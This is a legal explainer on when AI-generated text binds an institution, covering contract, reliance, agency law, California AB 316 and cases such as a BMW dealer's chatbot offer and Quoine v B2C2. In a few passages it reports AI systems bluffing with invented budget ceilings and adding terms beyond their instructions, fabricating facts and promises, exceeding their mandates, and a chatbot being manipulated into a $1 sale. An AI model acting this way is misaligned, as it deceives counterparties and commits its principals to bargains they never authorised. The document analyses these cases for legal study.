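# When AI-Generated Text and Decisions Become Legally Binding, and How Institutions Can Control Them

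## What makes an AI output binding

Companies and public bodies use AI systems, most of them built on large language models, to write to customers, prepare records for regulators, start payments and draft official notices. Much of that text has no legal effect, but some of it commits the organisation behind the system by becoming part of a contract, giving someone a claim for compensation, moving money, or changing what a citizen owes the state. No single legal test determines which text is binding. Contract law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), banking law and administrative law each have their own rules, and courts and legislatures wrote nearly all of them with people in mind.

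The legal effect of an AI-generated sentence depends on who issues it and how it is used. For example, an AI system might write "We will accept payment on the 30th" about a customer's bill that is due on the 15th. If the sentence stays in an internal draft that nobody sends, it changes nothing. If a chatbot on the company's website displays it and the customer replies "agreed", the company may have changed its contract. If the customer instead says nothing, waits until the 30th to pay and is charged a late fee, the dispute is over whether the company can go back on a statement the customer acted on. A finance manager who signs a record containing the same date vouches for it. If software reads the date and collects the money on the 30th, the sentence takes effect without anyone agreeing to it. If the sender is a tax office with a statutory power to extend deadlines, the sentence may settle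 whether the recipient owes a penalty.

The wording is the same each time, but its effect depends on the standing the institution has given the output and on what someone does next. That standing is the output's *expressive authority*, meaning its power to count as the institution's own statement or act. This is a working label, not a legal term. *Release* is the step that sends an output out of the institution or into a system that will act on it. The *binding event* is when the output gains legal or financial effect. The two can coincide, as when a bank's software executes an instruction on arrival, or be weeks apart, as when a customer acts on an old email. Until the binding event, the institution can often still correct the output easily.

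### Five routes to a binding effect

Courts judge whether someone has assented to a contract by how their words and conduct appear to others. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay illustrate this with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case. Zehmer agreed in writing to sell a farm and later said he had been joking, but the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. An AI-generated message can satisfy this test because the test doesn't depend on a mind having produced the words, and US and UN rules on electronic contracting accept contracts that no person reviewed.

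Even without a contract, reliance protects someone who acts on a statement and would be worse off if it proved untrue or its maker withdrew it. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) describes the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, under which a court will probably enforce a promise, as far as justice requires, if the promisor should have expected it to induce action and it did. A false statement can also support a negligence claim, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the airline's chatbot misdescribed a fare.

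Certification is a signature or formal approval by which a person vouches for the content of a document. The signature gives the document its legal effect, even if a model wrote every word, and the signer is responsible for having signed.

Execution works differently because the output takes effect before any legal argument. A payment order is an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed or determinable sum to a beneficiary. When an order is in the right format and has valid credentials, the system moves the money before any dispute over who authorised it.

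Public bodies make an AI output binding through official issue. A statute lets them change a person's legal position without that person's consent. The change takes effect when the body formally issues the decision or, in many systems, only once it has also notified the person. Until then, an AI-generated penalty notice or decision letter is an enforcement draft that an official still has to review.

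| Route | Binding event | Whom it binds | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent | The other side accepts an offer, or the institution's output accepts theirs | Both parties | Hard without the other side's consent; a serious mistake that the other side knew of may undo it |
| Reliance | Someone acts on the statement to their cost | The institution, towards that person | Easy before the person acts; afterwards usually a matter of compensation |
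| Certification | A person signs or formally approves | The signer, and usually the organisation | A correction is often possible, but the signed original remains as evidence |
| Execution by a payment system | The system carries out the instruction | The account holder, if the law treats the instruction as authorised | Often hard once the money has left; depends on the payment method and the recipient |
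| Official issue under a statute | The body issues the decision | The public body and the person it addresses | Depends on the statute: withdrawal, internal review, appeal or court |

A single output can become binding by more than one route. A renewal letter with a new price may be an offer to the customer and may also trigger a direct debit.

### Authority and attribution

Every route raises the question of whose act the output was. *Attribution* is the legal rule that treats what a system did as the act of a particular person or organisation. Its oldest model is agency law, under which a principal acts through an agent. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that this law is strict because people may act through others but do not escape liability or the other consequences of their choices by doing so.

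The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the version of the rules that US lawyers usually cite. It summarizes case law, so courts may find it persuasive but are not bound by it. An agent has *actual authority* to do something when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. This authority can go beyond express instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document overnight, for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. If one carrier charges $95 and another $75, the agent has implied authority to choose the more expensive one for its reliability. The agent does not have authority to spend $150, and may owe the principal the extra $50. Authority usually extends only to what a reasonable person would think the task requires. In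 an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent taking a package across the country has no authority to buy a games console on the way.

For software, the nearest counterpart to actual authority is its configuration, which includes its standing instructions, the tools it can call, and its spending limits. Gervais and Nay argue that a loosely worded instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" is a broad mandate, and that a principal who grants discretion bears the risk of the outcome.

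*Apparent authority*, which protects outsiders, exists when a third party reasonably believes that the actor may bind the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If a company invites customers to follow a link to a chatbot to sort out problems with their orders, it has given them some reason to trust the chatbot's answers about orders. Helms and colleagues contrast this with a bot advertised only as a way to find out where a parcel is. If that bot promises free international shipping, the company can argue that nothing on its website suggested the bot had authority to do so.

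Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe in it. So an internal memo withdrawing a chatbot's power to discuss due dates does not affect a customer who has not seen it. The Restatement also says that a person who never held anyone out as an agent can be liable to someone who justifiably changed position because they believed an agent was acting for that person. This applies if the person carelessly caused the belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. By analogy, a company that learns that its chatbot is offering extensions and lets it continue for a week is in a poor position to deny them.

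*Ratification* is later approval of an unauthorised act, by words, conduct or sometimes silence. It makes the act binding, generally as if the principal had authorised it from the start. The principal must normally know the material facts and must accept the whole transaction, including its burdens. If the accounts team reads the chatbot's message, moves the due date to the 30th in its ledger and thanks the customer, the company has adopted the promise, even if the chatbot had no authority to make it. Staff who think they are only updating records can therefore bind an institution to a promise that no one there chose to make.

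### The program as a tool and the program as an agent

Strictly, none of these rules apply to software, because the common law requires an agent to be a person. The Restatement's commentary, as Helms and colleagues quote it, instead classes computer programs as "the instrumentalities of the persons who use them", with the same consequences when they malfunction as any other instrument. It gives the example of a dog, which is likewise its owner's instrument and not an agent. The owner trains the dog to go into town with a pack, and a shopkeeper loads the pack with beer and bills the owner. If the dog then begins to make trips of its own accord, the owner must pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that some of the visits were not the owner's doing.

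*Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) defends this tool theory and traces it through cases about vending machines, car-park ticket machines and automated order confirmations. Courts resolved all of these cases without asking whether the machine was an agent. Legal scholars such as Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued instead that a program with discretion functions like an agent and that the law should treat it as one. Gervais and Nay take a middle position, calling AI systems "non-personal agents" that have no rights or duties of their own and whose conduct the law attributes to a human or corporate principal.

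The theories mostly produce the same result when a company's own chatbot makes a customer a plausible promise, but their results differ in less straightforward cases. Under the tool theory, Helms and colleagues ask whether customers reasonably understand the chatbot to be an approved means of dealing with the company, a test they acknowledge closely resembles apparent authority.

One issue is who bears the losses from errors. Chopra and White use the example of an online auction where a buyer relies on the site's bidding program. In a specification error, the program follows a rule that the buyer set wrongly, such as too high a maximum bid. In an induction error, it enters a contract the buyer never authorised. In a malfunction, a software or hardware fault keeps the buyer's rules from producing the intended result. Chopra and White would make the buyer bear losses from specification errors.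 Losses from the other two would fall at first on the buyer or the seller, who could recover them from the site's operator. They object that the tool theory would leave the buyer with all of these losses. Seng and Tan reply that this objection assumes only one tool, when the buyer, the seller and the site each have a program working for them. They argue that the site is responsible for malfunctions because it developed and runs all three programs, while the buyer and seller each answer for their own instructions. This is persuasive for a single platform, but it is less help to a company that licenses a model from one firm, buys hosting from another and writes the instructions itself, because the parties will first dispute whose tool failed.

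The difference is sharper for harm outside contract. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a program counts as something like an employee, the institution using it could be liable in the same way. Under the tool theory, the claimant must show that the institution itself was careless in selecting, testing, operating or monitoring the system. Seng and Tan think the difference is small in practice, since someone must prove a fault in the program either way. But it would matter to a claimant suing an institution with well-documented testing, because carelessness would be harder to prove.

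The agency and tool theories also differ on how to treat a program's statements about its own powers. A human agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming it, because the belief in that authority must trace back to the principal. Under that rule, a chatbot's statement that "I am able to change your due date" does little to establish its authority. If the chatbot is a tool, however, the statement is arguably the company's own, made through its equipment. The tool theory may therefore be harsher on the company, even though it sounds more modest about AI.

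Agency also depends on being able to hold the agent responsible, which isn't possible with software. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the outsider or the principal, but a program has no money and can't be deterred by penalties. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for wayward agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that agency law is best used as a list of problems to solve, and that much of the solution lies in engineering, such as software interfaces that limit what an AI agent can do.

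Both theories assume that the institution put the system in a position to speak for it, and a claim in China failed because the developer had not done this. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about a university. The app invented a campus, insisted that it existed, and promised 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim on 29 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) reported the court's reasoning that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot serve as a company's messenger, agent or representative. Sixth Tone also reported the narrower ground that the developer had never authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

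The court's broader ground, on its own, would sit badly with the tool theory, which binds people through things that have no personality. The narrower ground fits it well, because a general-purpose app discussing someone else's university is not doing its maker's business in the way that a shop's chatbot is when it quotes a price. German courts have meanwhile attributed outputs readily in disputes over false information. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's statements and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) recounts. Another court described Google's AI search summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

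### Authorising a system and approving one output

An institution may approve an AI system after careful testing without ever having approved a particular sentence it later produces. This distinction doesn't matter for a calculator, because approving the calculator approves its sums. But a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a separate rule picks among them, often partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

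Startari (2026), in *Delegation to a Probability Distribution*, builds an argument on this. An immigration authority lawfully adopts a generative system for eligibility decisions. The statute, the applicant's file, the model version and the settings all stay fixed. One run returns "approve" and the next returns "reject". Both followed the approved procedure, so the approval of the procedure cannot explain why either answer is the authority's decision. In Startari's notation, *G* is the procedure (a model, a selection rule and the institution's constraints), *X* is the case file, and *P(O | X; G)* is the resulting spread of probabilities over possible outputs. The claim is then

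Auth(*G*) ⇏ Auth(*o*) for every output *o* that has a non-zero probability under *P(O | X; G)*.

Authorising a procedure does not imply authorising everything it might produce. This distinction matters only when the procedure could produce more than one outcome on the same facts, those outcomes differ in legal effect, and no other rule already settles which one counts. For example, a system that words the same approved notice in ten ways raises no difficulty, because every version has the same legal effect.

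A legal decision can depend on chance if the law sets the rules in advance. Startari gives the example of a statute that creates one hundred identical licences for a thousand equally qualified applicants and orders a lottery. The law specifies who may enter, how the draw works and what winning means. The immigration authority has no comparable rules. It could correct this by restricting the system so that every possible output is lawful, by adopting a legal rule for choosing among repeated runs, or by having an official decide the case independently and treat the output as advice. Having an official just click "accept" does little to help, because the click does not explain why this answer should be accepted rather than the opposite one, which was equally available. Setting the model to give the same answer every time removes the variation, but that answer could still be wrong.

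In private dealings, as opposed to government, agency law has long addressed when an agent's acts bind its principal. Gervais and Nay ran one hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents, and all ended in agreement. The agents wrote terms that appeared nowhere in their instructions and bluffed by inventing budget ceilings. Gervais and Nay conclude that this behaviour strengthens the case for binding the principal, who chose to delegate discretion and is usually better placed than the other side to know what the system might do.

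That is sound for contracts, where the other side's reasonable belief closes Startari's gap for each output within the mandate. It applies poorly to the immigration case, because the applicant made no bargain and an outsider's belief cannot settle whether the authority used its power validly. Certification is stricter still, because the signer vouches for a specific document and must know what it contains, even if they generally trust the system that wrote it.

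Technical permissions do not establish legal authority either. An access credential can show that a system was allowed to send a message or open an account. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols for AI agents cannot show who is legally responsible for an agent, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

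### Laws against blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who loses the argument over attribution cannot then claim that nobody is at fault because the system acted by itself. Assembly Bill 316 ruled out that defense by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a digital rights group.

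A provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It therefore applies to a business that deploys a chatbot as well as the firm that built the model. It defines artificial intelligence broadly, to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

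The statute does not make any AI output binding or create a new claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence, and the attempt it cited, by Air Canada, failed. The bill was therefore largely preventive. The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text addresses that concern by preserving other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and whether someone else shared the fault.

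Defendants have the most room left to argue about foreseeability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) observes that machine learning systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers do not foresee, and that courts may struggle as a result. A company can no longer argue that the AI acted alone, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected what happened. Blycha and colleagues consider this second argument weak and getting weaker. They argue that the legal test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice of that kind of harm. The argument now seems unlikely to succeed for a false promise by a customer-service chatbot. The statute also does not define "harm", so its role is less clear in a suit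 that seeks only to enforce a generated promise than in a suit for injury or loss.

### Proposals for legal personality

Some writers would instead let the AI system itself bear legal rights or duties. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament suggested eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a specific legal status as "electronic persons". Seng and Tan describe the accompanying ideas of individual registration and compulsory insurance. More recently, according to Desai and Riedl, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have argued that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon and that the law should then treat it as it treats humans.

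Some precedents support a limited legal status for AI systems. Ships and companies have legal personality without being human. A child can bind a parent as the parent's agent while lacking the capacity to make most contracts personally, so an agent evidently does not need full legal standing. A registered and insured system would also give claimants a definite defendant when no individual intended what happened.

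Seng and Tan answer that people stand behind every ship and company, and that a child acting as an agent must at least understand the task. Their other objections are practical. A program owns no assets and feels no sanction, and it may consist of many smaller programs, some belonging to other firms, so it is hard to say exactly what one would register. They also argued in 2021 that existing systems had no true autonomy and could not handle a wide range of new tasks, but that argument is now dated. In Gervais and Nay's other experiment, AI agents faced escalating technical failures over fifty trials, switched programming languages or wrote workarounds when their tools broke, and never drifted to a different goal. The objections about assets and sanctions still hold because they do not depend on how capable the program is.

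Michael Duffy, a legal scholar whom the Senate committee quoted in support of AB 316, also warns that if the AI system is the defendant, the firms that built and profited from it could avoid being sued. Gervais and Nay think legal personality is unnecessary because attribution to a human or corporate principal already gives claimants someone to sue.

Company law may supply part of what the proposals seek without any new legal status. Gervais and Nay argue that the law of several US states allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is then the legal person that signs the contracts and answers the claims. Emad Dahiyat, whose proposal Seng and Tan discuss, would require businesses to run their AI agents through such companies, with duties to disclose the agents' contracting terms and capabilities. But liability is generally limited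 to the company's own assets, so a company with little capital and no insurance could make binding promises that it has no means to keep.

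## Deciding whether a generated message has formed a contract

A court deciding whether an AI-generated message formed a contract asks mostly the same questions it would ask about a letter. Was the message an offer? Did the other side accept it before the sender withdrew it? Was the message the institution's own act? Does this kind of contract have to be in writing or signed? Does a mistake undo the contract? This order is practical because if the claim fails on acceptance, the court doesn't have to consider the harder arguments about machines.

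A Canadian dispute from 2026 shows how much can depend on the early questions. Zack Giacomelli asked the dealer BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 X3, which needed expensive repairs. The dealer's chatbot, "Quinn from BMW Toronto", replied by text and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. Giacomelli asked for more, and Quinn suggested an appointment that afternoon. Moments later a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer. The figure was an error, and the car was worth about C$20,000 to the dealer. After the broadcaster CBC News made enquiries, the dealer reinstated the first figure and Giacomelli accepted it immediately, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). No court ruled on the original exchange, but a dealers' association and the lawyer CBC consulted gave opinions on it.

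### Contracts that no person reviewed

Legislatures dealt with the most obvious objection, that a machine cannot make a contract, well before chatbots could hold a conversation. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it (section 7001(h) in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*). An electronic agent is a program that acts or responds without an individual reviewing its actions at the time.

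The rule applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act contains no test for attribution, so a claimant has to find one in other law, usually state law. The word "solely" also limits the rule, because a contract that lacks a valid acceptance still fails, whether a program or a person wrote the messages.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes. E-SIGN lets a state's version of UETA replace E-SIGN's general rules. Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with an individual, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that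 the click will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms in both cases.

Under UETA's comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from the way people program and use the machine. The Act was written with preset programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. But the comments also anticipate programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they leave courts free to read the definition of "electronic agent" to cover them.

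The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide explains that the Model Law covers both systems that follow set rules and systems whose output is not fixed in advance (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract, or any step towards it such as an offer or an acceptance, cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed it. The Model Law uses the word "action" instead of "decision" to avoid implying that a system has a will of its own.

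Ontario had a rule of this kind long before Quinn. Its Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 permits contracts through electronic agents, so BMW Toronto could not have won merely by showing that Quinn was software. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* traces the Canadian statutes to an earlier UNCITRAL model.

### Offer, counteroffer and withdrawal

An offer is a statement that a reasonable recipient would take as a willingness to be bound as soon as they agree. Advertisements and rough valuations are usually not offers. Quinn's figure looks more like one. *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, from TC Walker Lawyers (the firm of Tanya Walker, whom CBC consulted), describes a written quote that identified the customer and the car, specified an amount, and included a statement that it would remain valid until 29 May 2026.

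Under the traditional common law rule, the dealer could withdraw its offer before that date if it told Giacomelli before he accepted, because a promise to keep an offer open binds only if the other side gave something in return. Most US states have a stricter rule for merchants. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who promises in a signed writing to hold open an offer to buy or sell goods cannot revoke it during the stated period, up to three months. An American business whose chatbot adds "valid until Friday" to a quote may be unable to withdraw it before Friday, if the quote counts as signed.

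Giacomelli named a higher figure instead of accepting the C$27,162.79. The Court of Appeal for Ontario, quoting a leading textbook, has held that "an acceptance must correspond precisely to the terms of the offer". Under Canadian law, a reply on different terms is at most a counteroffer, which the other side must accept in turn.

In *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, the Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario bases its opinion on this rule. It argues that the counteroffer rejected the original offer, and that the salesperson's call then made it clear that the offer was no longer available. On either ground, Giacomelli had no offer left to accept.

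One possible answer to the first ground is that Giacomelli was only enquiring whether the other side would improve its terms. Common law courts distinguish such an enquiry from a counteroffer, and an enquiry leaves the original offer standing. He seems to have asked for more partly to see what would happen, but he named a price, which looks more like a counteroffer than a question. Even if the first offer survived, he had not accepted it when the salesperson called.

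The accounts drawn from CBC's report differ on how Quinn answered the counteroffer. In The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, the customer asked for C$28,000 and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable". Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* puts the request at C$28,500 and adds that Quinn said "the team" would consider it. In both accounts, Quinn proposed to "lock in today at 3:30".

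If Quinn's reply was an acceptance, the parties had a contract before the phone call, and it was too late for the salesperson to withdraw. The price would then have been C$28,000 or C$28,500, more than the dealer eventually paid. If the team still had to consider the figure, a reasonable customer would have expected a further reply, and the two sides were to settle the deal at the 3:30 appointment.

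Walker put more weight on the appointment. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports her view that Giacomelli had not accepted the offer, but that he could reasonably think an agreement was in place because the chatbot had arranged a meeting and talked of locking it in. Her firm's own article is more cautious. It says the timing of the withdrawal may matter more than the use of AI, and acknowledges that a court might find no contract.

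The association has the better argument if Quinn referred the figure to the team, because a customer who has just read that other people must consider the price cannot easily claim it was agreed. Walker's view is stronger if Quinn wrote only that the figure sounded reasonable and that they should lock it in, because those words would sound like acceptance from a human buyer. The outcome of a dispute over several thousand dollars could therefore depend on a few polite words in a generated message. The later deal does not raise this problem because the dealer made a new offer and Giacomelli accepted it.

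### Whose message it was

The dealer's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that Quinn's job was to relay offers people had made, and that the dealership had never programmed it to negotiate contracts independently. Giacomelli could not see that limit on Quinn's authority. He had contacted the dealership and received a reply from something that presented itself as a member of its staff. According to Carscoops, Quinn never disclosed that it was an AI. The message would count as the dealer's under either the tool theory or the rules on apparent authority.

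Section 9 of UETA leads to a similar result by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the drafters' comments, the output of a person's electronic agent counts as that person's act, as when a computer issues purchase orders in its owner's name.

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, for instance by accepting a trading platform's rules. Without such a procedure, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that help to identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. A dealer that rents its chatbot from a software company is still the user, and any claim it has against the supplier is a separate matter. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent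 attribution to the user, although it may matter later, when the court considers mistake.

The dealers' association also questions whether a chatbot can bind a dealership at all. Ontario requires people who sell cars for a dealer to register with a regulator, the Ontario Motor Vehicle Industry Council, and a chatbot cannot register. This seems a weak defence, because the registration rule exists largely to protect customers, and a dealer relying on it would be using its own choice of an unregistered negotiator to escape a customer's claim. Article 10 of the Model Law similarly provides that using an automated system does not excuse a failure to comply with the law.

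The dispute may not have depended on a chatbot's authority, because Walker's firm states that a human sales consultant sent the quote. If so, the sender had ordinary authority to deal with customers, and how the figure got into the document matters only to the question of mistake.

### Writing and signature

Most contracts need no particular form, but legislatures require one for some important deals, such as sales of land and guarantees. E-SIGN and UETA leave these requirements in place but let electronic records and signatures satisfy them.

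A contract can be formed and still be unenforceable, as in a recent British Columbia case described by the Canadian law firm BLG (2025). Kyle Garvey emailed a counteroffer for a property, and when the buyer, Ross, accepted it, Garvey replied with a thumbs-up emoji. The court found that the parties had made a contract but refused to enforce it, because provincial law required a signed document for land and the emoji was not a signature. In reaching that view, the court followed a dissent in an earlier Saskatchewan case, so Canadian judges do not yet agree on when an informal symbol counts as a signature.

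The two opinions on the BMW case conflict over whether the contract had to be in writing. The dealers' association says Ontario law required a written and signed contract, but does not name the rule. Walker's firm says only a few kinds of deal must be in writing, and its list does not include selling a used car. The association may be thinking of the rules for licensed dealers, but breaking a paperwork rule does not necessarily release a dealer from the bargain.

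The question would be more serious in the United States, where the Uniform Commercial Code generally requires a signed writing to enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more. The writing must also state a quantity, so an emailed promise to buy "widgets" with no number would not qualify. Under UETA, a signature can be any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intention of signing, so a typed name at the end of an email can count. The drafters also accept that a name printed by a company's automated ordering system can be the company's signature. On that reasoning, a dealer that sets up a chatbot to end every text with the dealer's name has probably signed those texts, though a court could still find that the name was only a greeting.

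Businesses should also check whether customers can keep a copy. Where the law requires a contract or other record to be in writing, E-SIGN allows a court to deny effect to an electronic version if the people entitled to it cannot retain and accurately reproduce it. UETA has a stricter rule for senders, under which a company cannot enforce a record against a customer if its system prevents the customer from saving or printing it. A company may therefore be unable to enforce terms shown in a chat window that disappears when the session ends.

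### When a mistake undoes the deal

A person who makes a bad bargain normally has to keep it. The main exception for one side's error, known as unilateral mistake, depends on what the other side knew. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article on Singapore law, sets out a strict version. The mistake must concern a fundamental term, and at common law the contract is void only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. Under American law, the mistaken party may be able to escape the contract even if the other side only had reason to know of it.

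Shadbolt told CBC that a staff member had miscommunicated, so Quinn mistook the loan balance for the price the dealer was willing to pay. This was a mistake about price, which is a fundamental term, but the dealer would have struggled to show that Giacomelli knew, or should have known, about the mistake. The offer was about 36 percent above the dealer's real figure, which is large but not absurd for a used car. The exact match between the offer and his loan balance also had an innocent explanation, because dealers often arrange deals around what a customer owes. Quinn described the result as "no money owing, and no cash back".

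Jalopnik contrasts this with an earlier incident in which a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe SUV for $1. That user could hardly have claimed to believe the price was genuine. The more a customer has engineered an output, the more easily the institution can prove what the customer knew.

Section 10 of UETA covers errors in electronic transactions, but it gives little help to a business whose own system made the error. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 in a company's ordering program, for example, can undo the order if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. On learning of the error, the shopper must promptly tell the company and take reasonable steps to return anything received, and must not have used or benefited from it. The company cannot remove this right by contract.

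The section contains no matching right for the company. If its electronic agent makes the error, the company must rely on ordinary mistake law, unless the two sides agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and the other side failed to use it. The drafters wanted to give businesses a reason to build in safeguards, and they expected the business to control the program.

The Model Law's optional Article 8 is the first international rule written for surprising outputs from AI systems. It starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output, and then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on an action if two things are both true:

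- the party whose system it was could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The exception covers programming errors and outside interference, as well as systems that worked as designed but produced an unforeseen result. A party that successfully invokes it can defeat the whole contract or remove a single term. The parties can agree on a different rule, and the article leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place.

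The first condition depends partly on how precisely a court describes "the action." If the court asks whether a company could have expected *some* wrong price, the answer is usually yes and the exception fails, because any company using a language model knows that the model sometimes states false things. The answer may be no if the court asks about *this* price for *this* car. UNCITRAL's guide favours the narrower question because it refers to the circumstances of the particular action. It also suggests that information about how the system works may be relevant, so a supplier's warning about invented prices could count against a deployer that ignored it.

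If Article 8 had applied in Ontario, BMW Toronto would probably have failed on the second condition. Giacomelli did not know that he was dealing with a chatbot, and nothing about the figure made the error obvious. Disclosing the chatbot might have helped the dealer, because a customer who knows that a machine produced a price has more reason to question a strange one, but this price would not have seemed strange even then.

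Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle these matters beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for this purpose. The May 2026 version was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not adopted.

### When the party who should have noticed is a program

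In the BMW case, the side that might have spotted the error was a person, and a court could have asked him what he thought. *Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, is the leading case where that side was an algorithm. B2C2, a trading firm, used the algorithm to buy and sell cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the outside price data that normally kept its market supplied with orders. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying Ether for them at the best price available.

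Almost the only offers left were B2C2's. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one Ether, for when the algorithm lacked enough market data. The market rate was around 0.04 bitcoin, so the trades went through at roughly 250 times that rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day without B2C2's consent, and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable.

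In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the customers on the other side of the trades had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. But no person on either side was watching when the programs traded, so the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the court did so because an algorithm of this kind generally only carries out its programmer's instructions. Any knowledge behind B2C2's offer therefore had to be that of its programmer, Boonen.

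The test was whether Boonen had actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would accept the algorithm's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge considered only what he knew when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the appeal judges also considered what he knew from then until each contract was formed. A programmer who later learns that the system is exploiting an error, and lets it run, can therefore fall within the test.

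Boonen lacked the necessary knowledge, since he had set the fallback price to protect against abnormal conditions. The majority also found no mistake of the relevant kind. According to the Asia Law Network's summary, the error was an assumption about how the platform would operate, and Quoine's side was responsible for programming limits that blocked such trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

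The majority's test works because someone chose the number 10. A language model's operator may write instructions such as "get a good price", but nobody chooses each reply the model sends. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the gap that *Quoine* left, discusses whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

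None of the candidates fits well. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the deal, and the employee who wrote its instructions knows the company's aims but not the specific offer. If a court required someone to have foreseen that offer, the user of an unpredictable model would almost never have the knowledge needed to undo a contract. A company's AI purchasing agent could accept an obvious misprint, such as a $90,000 machine listed at $90, and the company could keep the bargain because no employee had seen it. Companies would therefore be more likely to keep such bargains if they monitored their systems less closely.

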